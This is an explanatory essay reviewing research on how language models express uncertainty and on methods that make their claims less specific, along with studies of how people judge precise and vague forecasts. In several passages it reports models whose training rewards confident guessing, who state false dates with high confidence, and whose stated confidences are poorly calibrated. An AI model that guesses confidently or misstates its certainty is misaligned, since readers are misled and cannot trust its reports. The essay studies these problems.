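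Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their hedges came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan removed that option, the average correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, but much less from the choice of hedge. A prompt of the kind that had improved faithfulness in MetaFaith made the hedges even harder to tell apart.

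Readers presumably care more about whether an answer is right than whether the model would repeat it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared the confidence in models' wording with correctness on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5's wording scored 0.50 by default and 0.53 with an instruction to hedge when unsure, while asking it for a percentage gave 0.72. For Claude Sonnet 4, wording worked better than percentages. Its wording went from 0.62 to 0.82 with the hedging instruction, while its percentages scored 0.49, no better than chance.

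One possible explanation for poor hedging is that models can't translate a probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested this step on its own by supplying the probabilities in the prompt. For each of 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood, nine models had to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 did this almost perfectly. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and its choices were on average 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to those phrases. Most of the others, which were mainly small open models, did much worse.

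This makes translation from numbers into words an unlikely cause in at least one recent large model. GPT-5.4 could describe a 15% chance correctly when given the number. The experiment did not test whether it would assign 15% to a date it had produced itself, or choose suitable words if it did.

The models also had to say how certain the estimates were, judging by how closely the 100 figures agreed. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and every model relied on a few moderate phrases like "somewhat certain". This is less serious than it looks, because a person might reasonably use the same phrase for the most scattered set of estimates and the tightest. For an event with roughly even odds, their standard deviations were about 7 and 1.6 percentage points.

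### Why training may favour an exact answer

Kalai and colleagues argue in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" that most benchmarks reward guessing, because only a correct answer earns a point. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew the date, which went against that incentive.

The same grading also rewards precise answers over cautious ones. Suppose the answer key for the library question gives a specific day and the grader accepts nothing broader. The probabilities used earlier then give these expected scores.

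| Answer | Chance of being true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "10 June" | 12% | 0.12 |
| "Probably 10 June" | 12% for the date | 0.12 |
| "June" | 80% | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |

The least likely claim scores the most. The hedge scores the same as the flat statement, so this kind of grading doesn't reward a model for hedging or for hedging accurately. A fairly small penalty for wrong answers would change the order. If a wrong answer lost *c* points, naming the day would score 0.12 − 0.88*c* on average, which is below zero once *c* is more than about 0.14.

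Kalai and colleagues also explain why models are especially prone to false answers about birthdays. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from its training text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but tests that give no credit for declining discourage this.

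This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from the grading. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide more direct evidence that later training makes models overconfident. They compared the average gap between confidence and accuracy in six models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in a chat format widened it by another 2.7. The smaller Gemma model's gap grew from 6 points to 42.

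One reason may be the reward models that developers use at this stage to score a model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. A model trained on such scores would learn to sound sure. Neither study compared answers at different levels of detail, so it remains an inference that training makes models more likely to name a day than a month.

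Training can also make a model's hedges a better guide to whether its answers are right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers measured how much its repeated answers to 200 questions disagreed, then trained it on answers whose hedges matched the level of disagreement. On a different set of questions, the score for telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, which is harder, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

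### Is a narrow range a reasonable trade?

People also give ranges that are too narrow, as Yaniv and Foster's students did, but Yaniv and Foster doubted that this was simply bad judgment. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have developed this defence further. They argue that people answering a question they are unsure about are usually guessing, and that a good guess balances the chance of being right against how informative it is to the listener. If this defence also applies to language models, the FermiEval results look less like a fault.

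Their example is an election in which Joe has a 45% chance of winning, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If a friend asks what will happen, "Joe will win" is a natural guess, even though it is more likely to be false than true. "Joe or Don" is more likely to be true but rules out only Ron. The best guess also depends on the question. If the friend asks "Will Joe win or lose?", the best guess is that he'll lose, because both answers are now equally informative and losing is more likely.

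The same applies to the library example. A model that gives 10 June a 12% chance can sensibly answer "10 June" when asked for the day, and "probably not" when asked whether it will be 10 June. Both answers follow from the same probabilities, even though they sound contradictory.

Dorst and Mandelkern use this idea to explain odd results in experiments on people. In one study, people's 80% ranges contained the truth only 39% of the time. When the researchers asked for the two ends separately (a number the truth was very likely above, then one it was very likely below), the ranges contained the truth 57% of the time. The two methods logically ask for the same thing, but a narrow range is more informative than a wide one, whereas "at least 50 million" and "at least 60 million" are equally complete answers to a request for a lower limit. In another study, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated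 that only about six of them were right, which suggests that the ranges were guesses.

Some of the evidence on models fits this account. The ranges from the FermiEval models, like those people give, changed little with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities implied wider ranges than it wrote, much as people privately expect several of their own ranges to be wrong. Models learn from text written by people, who usually want a useful estimate, so the models may well have learned the same habit.

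The account fits the multiple-choice results much less well. On Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, the pressure to be informative should disappear when the question is "How confident are you?", because "95%" is no more informative than "50%". Yet models asked that kind of question gave confidences totalling up to 315%, which pressure to be informative can't explain. These were different models from those in FermiEval, so the comparison isn't exact.

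Even if the theory explains why people give narrow ranges, it may not justify them. A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that people who understand what a 90% range is, and are paid to get it right, would be irrational to give a narrower one. Dorst replied that most experiments offer no proper incentive and that one is hard to design. If researchers reward accuracy, people will give huge ranges. If they reward having nine ranges out of ten correct, people can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss. He allowed that a better method might exist. The Winkler score is one, because it makes giving an honest range the best strategy on every question.

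The FermiEval prompt didn't mention the score, so the experiment can't show whether models would respond to that incentive. But the prompt did include the confidence level, an instruction to act as "a careful quantitative estimator" and a request for two numbers in a machine-readable format, so it would be hard to mistake for a friend's casual question.

Trading accuracy for information is also fair only if the other person can see the trade. People who hear "around 10 June" in conversation know roughly what kind of guess it is, but someone who reads "8 to 12 June, with 99% confidence" can't tell that the model's 99% ranges are right two times in three. They may book builders and movers based on that range.

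## Can a model show uncertainty by being less specific?

When a model's hedges and percentages don't reliably reflect what it knows, a developer can leave them out and make the claim less specific until it is likely to be true. Several research groups have built systems that do this automatically. Some compare many answers to the same question to find the right level of detail, while others ask the model how confident it is in each version of a claim.

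### A question set with several right answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates were wrong, but the year was right every time.

The usual grading would give "1958" no credit. GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Yona and colleagues built it from 12,452 questions in an existing set. They looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata (a public database of facts) and had Google's PaLM 2 model write the less specific answers. They checked 124 of the questions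 by hand and found no false answers, but about 6% included an answer too obvious to be informative, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

Dates suit this approach well because days belong to months and months to years. Names are harder to make less specific in a useful way. For example, a less specific answer to "Who is August von Hayek's child?" is "an economist", which is true of Friedrich Hayek but probably isn't what the person asking wanted to know.

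An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry on the list. Yona and colleagues score informativeness separately:

informativeness = e^(−λ(*i* − 1))

Here *i* is the position of the matching answer on the list, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. The most specific answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0.

The choice of λ determines how specific a model should be. The library probabilities used earlier (12% for 10 June, 45% for its week and 80% for June) give these expected scores.

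| Answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10 June" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "The week of 8 June" | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| "June" | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The best answer is the month in the first column, the week in the second and the day in the third. No value of λ is correct for every reader, since someone planning a summer needs less detail than someone booking a van.

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce coarser answers, called decoding with response aggregation, or DRAG. They sample several answers from the model, then have a model write the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them. The three dates for Bils become "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, the output is "I don't know", which should happen with DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday because they share no month or season.

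The researchers tested two sizes of PaLM 2. When the models answered normally, accepting less specific answers as correct raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points, because they rarely gave such answers. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points, which suggests that the models could often have given a correct, less specific answer where they had given a wrong detail.

For the smaller model, DRAG cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors by about as much, but the model then declined to answer around 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. However, coarse correct answers rose from about 5% to 20% under DRAG, which implies that fully specific correct answers fell from roughly 45% to 37%.

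### Conformal Linguistic Calibration, step by step

DRAG has no setting for how often the merged answer should be right. Jiang and colleagues, who prefer coarse claims to hedged ones, include such a setting in Conformal Linguistic Calibration. One of their examples is the question "When did Brexit happen?" The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020. The counts below are invented, but the answers join the set in the same order as in the paper.

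1. **Sample answers.** A model answers the question 100 times. Suppose 50 answers say 2020, 30 say 2016 and 20 say 2019.
2. **Group them.** A language model lists the distinct answers, and a similarity measure assigns each of the 100 to one of them. "January 2020" and "in 2020" could both count towards 2020.
3. **Build nested sets.** The smallest set contains only the most common answer, 2020. The next set adds the closest remaining answer, 2019, even though 2016 was more frequent. The last adds 2016. The three sets cover 50, 70 and 100 of the sampled answers.
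4. **Write a claim for each set.** A language model sees which answers are in the set and which are not, and writes a claim that fits only those inside. Here the claims might be "2020", "2019 or 2020" and "between 2016 and 2020".
5. **Choose a level.** Questions with known answers show how many of the 100 samples a claim has to cover for claims to be right often enough.

The third step puts closeness ahead of frequency because the sets must be easy to describe. A set containing 2020 and 2016 but not 2019 is hard to describe naturally, except perhaps as leap years.

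In the fourth step, Jiang and colleagues presented the answers as the beliefs of a person who might be wrong, and asked the model for a vaguer claim that summed up those beliefs. They did this because the model often ignored the false answers when all of them were presented as facts.

For the last step, Jiang and colleagues used a statistical procedure called Learn Then Test. They used half of the questions to measure how often claims were wrong at each threshold, where the threshold is the minimum number of samples a claim must cover. For each threshold, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above a chosen limit. A threshold passes if the test rejects that hypothesis, and the user can pick the passing threshold that keeps the most detail.

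If the chosen threshold is 70 of the 100 samples, the Brexit answer becomes "2019 or 2020", while a question on which 95 samples agree keeps its exact answer. Only the comparison with known answers shows how often answers at that threshold are wrong, because an answer that covers 70 samples doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right.

### What the guarantee promises

The procedure gives a guarantee of the form

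P(average error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the highest error rate the user will accept and δ is the acceptable chance that the promise fails. With ε = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 30% of claims are false on average. The 95% allows for bad luck in which questions ended up in the calibration half.

The guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to any particular answer. Suppose a quarter of the questions ask for dates. If 60% of the claims about dates were false and 20% of the others were, the average would be exactly 30% and the guarantee would hold, but someone who asked only about dates would get false answers most of the time. Like the correction to the FermiEval ranges, the guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the ones used for calibration, and it places no limit on how vague a claim can be.

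The method worked within those limits. Jiang and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions that people had typed into Google. Accuracy on the second half of each set stayed within the promised range and close to its lower end, so the claims were not much coarser than the target required.

Some of the claims are strange, though. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the answer changed from "Kiev" to a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to one anywhere in Ukraine. Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to rewrite a claim directly for a requested level of confidence. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", the model kept the date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or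 common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing and doesn't follow from the original date.

### Selective Abstraction and Amelia Earhart's birthday

The methods above handle one question with one answer, but a biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model could be certain of her nationality and profession, fairly sure of the year and unsure of the day.

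In Selective Abstraction, the model splits its text into atomic claims, each stating one fact about one thing, and rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, each of which must follow from the one before. The model rates these versions too, and the system keeps the most specific one rated above the threshold. If there is none, the system drops the claim. Finally, the model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

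Here is a ladder for Earhart's birthday, with invented ratings.

| Version of the claim | Confidence (invented) |
|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 55 |
| Born in July 1897 | 70 |
| Born in 1897 | 88 |
| Born in the 1890s | 97 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99 |

With a threshold of 85, the sentence becomes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897". A threshold of 60 would keep the month, and 95 would leave only the decade. A system that deleted uncertain claims would remove her birth from the sentence, and one that could only answer in full or refuse might give no biography.

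The models were good at making a claim less specific step by step. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand, and in 96.2% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

The ratings can't serve as the test that the studies of stated confidence lacked, even though the same model rates a day, a month and a year. The prompt includes the model's rating for the original claim and an instruction that a more general statement should get a higher one. If the ratings rise as the claims get more general, the model may only be following that instruction.

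### How much better is this than deleting claims?

Goren and colleagues measured *risk*, the share of claims that an automated checker could not support from Wikipedia, and *coverage*, the share of the original information that survives. For a single claim,

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type).

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The score can also be calculated in bits. Identifying one person in the database takes 23.6 bits, and knowing that the person was born in London provides about 9.2 of them, which is 0.39 of the total.

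A higher threshold lowers both risk and coverage. In one account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, 25.9% of the original claims were unsupported. A threshold of 90 reduced risk to 13.7% and kept 83% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced risk to 5.6% but removed more than half of the information, and a fatality rate of "at least 20%" became "double-digit".

The researchers compared methods across all thresholds by plotting risk against coverage and measuring the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompts were 183 requests for biographies from FactScore and 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects.

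Selective Abstraction beat deletion for every model on both benchmarks. The average improvement was 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact. The largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on FactScore.

The 35.61% is the relative reduction for GPT-5.2, which made the fewest errors to begin with. Its area fell from 11.64 to 7.49, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 60.43 to 44.56, a smaller percentage but almost four times the absolute reduction.

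The ladder accounts for only part of the benefit. In another comparison, the model was given each uncertain claim with its confidence rating and could rewrite it freely. Selective Abstraction was on average 7.13% better than this on FactScore and 8.28% better on LongFact, though it was very slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b on FactScore. Most of the improvement over deletion seems to come from letting the model generalise uncertain claims one at a time.

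### Making the answer shorter instead

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, also trade detail for accuracy, but by leaving facts out. In their Factuality-Controlled Generation, the user states what share of the facts in an answer should be correct, such as 90%. To create training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies, then removed the facts it was least confident about until the rest met the target. They then trained the same model on the results.

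Without any instruction about accuracy, none of the model's test biographies was entirely correct. After training, 23.6% were entirely correct when the user asked for 100% accuracy. The share meeting a 90% accuracy target rose from 5.5% to 12.6%.

These two results imply that a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors also meets a 90% target. Even with a 100% target, about three in four biographies contained at least one error.

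Gong and colleagues measure informativeness by counting facts. "Born in 1897" counts about as much as "born on 24 July 1897" on that measure, so giving only the year would barely lower the score. Their training examples contain fewer facts, but the remaining facts are as specific as before, so a biography of this kind would give either an exact birthday or none.

### Is it enough to ask the model to be less specific?

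All these systems need extra steps or extra training. In a small test with gpt-oss-120b, Selective Abstraction raised the average time per biography from 109 to 281 seconds. A simpler option is to tell the model to answer with as much detail as its uncertainty allows.

This worked fairly well in the GRANOLA experiments, where the instruction made PaLM 2 give coarse answers much more often. Goren and colleagues tried the same instruction on longer texts and found that, at the same coverage, it left more errors than Selective Abstraction, by an average of 12 percentage points on FactScore and almost 10 on LongFact. But for GPT-5.2 on LongFact, the difference was under two points.

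Asking for a particular level of confidence has been less successful. Goren and colleagues told the two gpt-oss models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, and the number made no consistent difference. Mistral-7B met a 90% target slightly less often when the prompt stated it (3.8%) than with no instruction (5.5%). When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to make claims vaguer, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever level they requested. Prompts can make these models vaguer, but haven't reliably done so by the right amount. Most of these models are small, and larger recent ones may do better.

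### Lenient grading

Any method that makes claims vaguer will score well if the grading doesn't penalize vagueness. Jiang and colleagues changed SimpleQA's grading instructions so that a general answer counts as correct. Their grader accepts "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model that gave only answers like these would get a perfect score. The same instructions still count a hedged wrong answer as wrong, so the test rewards giving less specific answers but not hedging.

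Jiang and colleagues made this change deliberately. Their guarantee concerns truth, and a grader that rejects true but general answers would measure something else. The procedure also lets the user choose the most specific level that meets the target, so an answer need not be as vague as "something" when "2019 or 2020" is accurate enough. These are good reasons to use the method, but they don't justify comparing its scores with those of models that answered in full. The paper reports that a small model using the method was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% in SimpleQA's original test, but the small model had an easier task because it could give less specific answers.

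GRANOLA is stricter, because its lists usually stop before an answer becomes trivial and its informativeness score falls as answers get coarser. Yona and colleagues concede that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model with no information about somebody with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" when asked where they were born, and will often be right. Yona and colleagues found that exact accuracy fell steeply for people and places with few Wikipedia page views, while accuracy at any level of detail held up under DRAG. They take this to mean that models know coarse facts about obscure people, but some of those answers could be lucky guesses. Whether an answer was a guess may not matter much to a reader who only wants the country.

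Selective Abstraction answers this objection best, because its coverage measure falls whenever a claim loses detail. But the measure is rough. When Goren and colleagues compared 500 coverage values with estimates from an AI agent that could search the web, only about half were within 0.05 of the agent's estimate. The measure also doesn't account for what the user asked. Replacing a full birth date with the year lowers coverage by the same amount whether the user wanted a general biography or needed the date for a birthday card.

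### When the model is confident and wrong

A threshold can't filter out errors the model makes with high confidence. Goren and colleagues include a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b. At a threshold of 75, the method had reduced his birth date to "the 1890s", but the text still said that he died on 11 August 1993. He actually died in January 1983. In a biography of the American footballer Darrius Heyward-Bey, even a threshold of 95 left his birth date as 23 January 1989, though he was born in February 1987.

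Cases like these make the final text misleading in a new way. A reader who notices that the biography gives only a decade for Cukor's birth may reasonably conclude that the exact date it gives for his death is well established.

On FactScore, the ratings from gpt-oss-120b scored 0.74 for separating true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. Goren and colleagues also asked the model whether each claim was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. That method scored 0.35, so false claims tended to get higher confidence than true ones. Gong and colleagues used a similar score to choose which facts to delete from their training examples, although their model was different and may have been better at telling true claims from false ones this way.

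Low overall accuracy also limits the benefit. In the small timing test, 81% of gpt-oss-120b's claims had no support in Wikipedia. Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 lowered this to 64%, so most claims were still unsupported.

Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the quality of the model and its confidence scores, and they recommend using it alongside better calibration and fact-checking. They also show that its advantage over deletion does not depend on one kind of score. When they replaced the model's ratings with the probabilities of the words in each claim, both methods did worse, but generalising still beat deleting by 26.8%, almost the same margin as before.

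They also describe how to choose a threshold from examples with known answers, so that average risk ends up near a target. This corrects a model that is too confident in general, but it can't fix one that gives a false date a higher confidence score than a true one. Any threshold low enough to keep the true date will keep the false one too.

### What happens to the best guess

In the invented example, the model was only 55% sure that Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, so the threshold removed the date even though it is correct. This will happen often, because if a model's confidence is accurate, 55% of the dates it is 55% sure of are correct, and an 85% threshold removes all of them.

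The answer "June" doesn't help a reader who can visit the library only once and wants to know which day to go. But for Mark Bils, the sampled dates were scattered over the year, so "1958" left out nothing useful.

Goren and colleagues acknowledge that abstraction can remove details the user values. Their main reply is that the threshold is adjustable, so a user who wants more detail can accept more risk. They also recommend telling readers when the system has made a claim less specific. At a given threshold, neither suggestion gives the reader the specific guess that abstraction removed. The systems have that guess, since Conformal Linguistic Calibration starts from the most common answer and Selective Abstraction starts from the original claim. They could give the guess along with the less specific claim, as in "in June, most likely the 10th", but that would bring back the hedge that Jiang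 and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Forecasts are harder still, and almost all the experiments use settled facts. Goren and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prediction, gpt-oss-120b's description of social media in 2035. The original answer names invented platforms and describes headsets and brain-computer interfaces. At a threshold of 95, only the claim that users will meet online and "interact with software systems created by technology" remains. That claim is very likely to be true, but it was already true when the model wrote it. When nobody can predict an event closely, the most specific claim that passes a strict threshold may be too general to be useful.

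### Did anyone test this on readers?

The four papers measure whether answers are true and how much information they retain, mostly with automated graders. None of their main results come from experiments on what readers believe or do after seeing a coarse answer.

The closest evidence is a small comparison by Goren and colleagues. They took 100 pairs of texts, each an original and a less specific version, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge three times which would be more useful to the person who asked, without telling it which was the original. The majority verdict favored the less specific version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

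The result was reversed for GPT-5.2, where the judge preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the less specific version in three. Goren and colleagues suggest that the two versions were often about equally accurate, so removing detail did not help. GPT-5.2 also had the 35.61% improvement over deletion, so a large gain on the risk and coverage measure does not guarantee a text that a judge would prefer. If newer models make fewer errors, coarsening may help them less, at least on questions they already answer well.

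The judge also had an advantage over most readers because it could look up facts on the web before deciding, so it could see when a vaguer text had avoided a mistake. Somebody who reads only "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897" doesn't know that the model dropped the full date. They may take the year as a sign of uncertainty about the day, or they may assume that a short biography didn't need the full date.

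## How do people judge precise and vague forecasts?

Most experiments on how readers respond to precision and uncertainty use human advisers or statistical models as the source. They cover quantities such as distances, prices, temperatures and sports scores. None of the experiments below tested a forecast of a calendar date, so applying their results to dates is an inference.

### Exact numbers sound confident

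Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) studied whether people take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two of their experiments. In one, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers had two decimal places (20.85 miles) and others were whole numbers (21 miles). Volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident. In the other, volunteers played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, and they preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 over those who suggested round figures like $60.

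Treating precision as a sign of confidence is sensible if people tend to round when they are unsure. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, tested this by showing 40 people a list of facts with four-digit answers, then asking for 20 of the answers from memory and a confidence rating for each. None of the correct answers ended in zero, but people rounded slightly more than half of theirs. A typical person's more precise answers tended to be the ones they were more confident about (an average correlation of 0.42) and, to a lesser extent, the more accurate ones (0.22). Precision was still weakly linked to accuracy after the researchers controlled for the confidence ratings, so it provided some information about accuracy that the ratings did not.

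Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these people made up the last digits they couldn't remember. The group is small, but the result makes sense, because exact numbers can only show confidence if the speaker rounds when unsure. Language models may be more like these seven, since PaLM 2 rarely gave a less specific answer in the GRANOLA experiments unless the researchers changed how it answered.

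Dates are also hard to round. Someone who says that Mount Everest is 9 km high shows that the figure is approximate without adding a caveat. But "10 June" has no rounder version, so a speaker who is unsure has to add a hedge or say something like "early June".

### Wide ranges are safer but sound less certain

A forecast that the temperature will rise by 2–6°C is at least as likely to be right as a forecast of 3–4°C, because the wider range contains the narrower one. This is called the extension rule. *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (Løhre and Teigen, 2017) reports five experiments on whether people follow it. In some, people read a forecast made with high or low confidence and estimated how wide its range would be, while in others they saw the range and estimated the forecaster's confidence.

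Some people thought a wide range was more probable because it includes more outcomes, while others thought it was less certain because a forecaster who knew more would have narrowed it. The first view, which is the logical one, was somewhat more common when the same person could compare wide and narrow ranges, but the second was slightly more common when different people saw each kind. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, so they are more like the people who saw only one kind of range.

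Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, tested how much people's judgments of forecasts depend on the question they are asked. Their first five experiments involved 923 students and online workers in Norway, Britain and the United States. Participants compared forecasts from two teams of climate scientists, such as a temperature rise of 1.1–6.4°C and one of 2.2–5.4°C. The researchers asked some participants which forecast conveyed more certainty, and others which was more certain to be correct.

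Either range is a reasonable answer to the question about conveying certainty, and most people chose the narrow one. The wide range is the only logical answer to the question about being correct, because it contains the whole narrow range. But only about 40% of people chose it, while 25% chose the narrow range and most of the others rated the two as equal. Across both kinds of question, 45% of responses treated the narrow range as more certain, and 26% treated the wide range as more certain.

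In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo and asked how intuitive, natural and logical each one seemed. The students slightly preferred the idea that wide ranges mean uncertainty, by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Students who were better with numbers did not lean more towards either view, so poor numeracy doesn't seem to explain the preference.

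People may trust precise statements more and also be more sceptical of them. Løhre and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Teigen in which people had more confidence in precise statements than in vague ones, but also picked the precise statement when asked which they would be more sceptical about.

For the library, these results suggest that many readers would think the person who said "some time in June" knew less than the person who said "10 June", even if both had read the same notice from the builders. A developer who makes a model's answers less specific so that more of them are true may also make the model sound less sure.

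### Any outcome inside the range counts as correct

People judge forecasts differently once they know what happened. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) asked 180 Norwegian students to compare two experts' forecasts of how much a lake would rise. One expert said "most likely" 40 cm, and the other said 20–60 cm. Before hearing the outcome, 59% of the students thought the first expert sounded more certain, and 20% chose the second.

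The students then learned that the water had risen by 40, 50, 60 or 70 cm, depending on their group. They rated the range as about equally correct at 40, 50 and 60 cm, and much less correct at 70 cm. Ratings of the exact 40 cm forecast fell with each extra 10 cm. The exact forecast scored higher than the range when the water rose by 40 cm, and lower in the other three groups. Ratings of the experts' competence and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

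The edges of a range affected people's judgments even when they were clearly somewhat arbitrary. In another experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach between 4 and 7 km, and another gave a 90% chance of between 2 and 9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same beliefs about the flood, and a good 50% range should miss half the time. But when the flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, people rated the wide forecast 6.06 out of 7 for correctness on average, and the narrow one 3.17.

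Students rated a wide forecast higher than a narrow one even when the narrow one's best guess was closer to the truth. Some read that a flood would reach between 2 and 8 km, most likely 5 km, while others read that it would reach between 5 and 7 km, most likely 6 km. The flood reached 8 km, which only the wide range included.

These ratings seem to contradict Yaniv and Foster's United Nations example, in which most people preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value over a wide range that included it. Teigen and colleagues point out that such studies asked people which estimate they preferred, not which was more accurate. The same person could reasonably call the wide range correct and the narrow one more useful.

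Stating a probability also changed which forecaster seemed more certain. In a volcano experiment without probabilities, 88% of people thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain. In the flood experiment, where the wide range came with "90%" and the narrow one with "50%", 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. Adding "80% likely" to "some time in June" may therefore make a forecaster seem much less ignorant.

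### What if a forecast misses by one day?

ChatGPT's first answer in The Jerusalem Post's exercise was 1 March, and the attack came on 28 February. If people judge a date as they judged the 40 cm forecast, they should see this as a near miss and much better than Claude's answer of 7 or 8 March. They might instead treat the date as a one-day range, which the attack fell outside. Even then, ChatGPT should get some credit, because people in the flood experiment judged small misses less harshly than large ones.

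A wrong forecast might even get credit for being bold. Teigen and colleagues describe an experiment by McKenzie and Amin in which two students predicted the height of the next person to enter a room. One said over 6 feet 8 inches and the other said under. The person was 6 feet 7 inches tall, but most people preferred the wrong prediction, presumably because so few people are close to that height.

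But the press gave ChatGPT little credit, and the headlines went to Grok. This suggests that the public may treat a date as simply right or wrong, although news coverage is weaker evidence than an experiment. Some purposes do require the exact date. Someone who takes 10 June off to visit the library gains nothing from a forecast that was a day out.

A range can also miss by a day, as ChatGPT's did when it gave a danger window of 1 to 6 March and the attack came on 28 February. If the window had started on 28 February, the boundary effect suggests that people would have judged the forecast about as correct as if the attack had come in the middle of the window.

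Looser wording can make people more forgiving of a forecast that misses slightly. In a further experiment, students filled in the amount by which the lake "can" rise, and most wrote 60 cm, the top of the official range. They still rated this forecast as fairly accurate when the water rose by 70 cm. By analogy, "the attack could come as early as 1 March" might have seemed reasonable after an attack on 28 February, although nobody tested this with dates.

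### Does admitting uncertainty make advice less persuasive?

A forecaster who says "I'm not sure" expresses personal doubt, whereas one who gives a range or a probability describes how uncertain the outcome is. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished between the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a set of 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, people were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

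People can like an adviser without following the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (2023), the same researchers tested whether people would follow advice when money was at stake. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted sports scores, COVID-19 deaths or other people's survey answers. They then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range.

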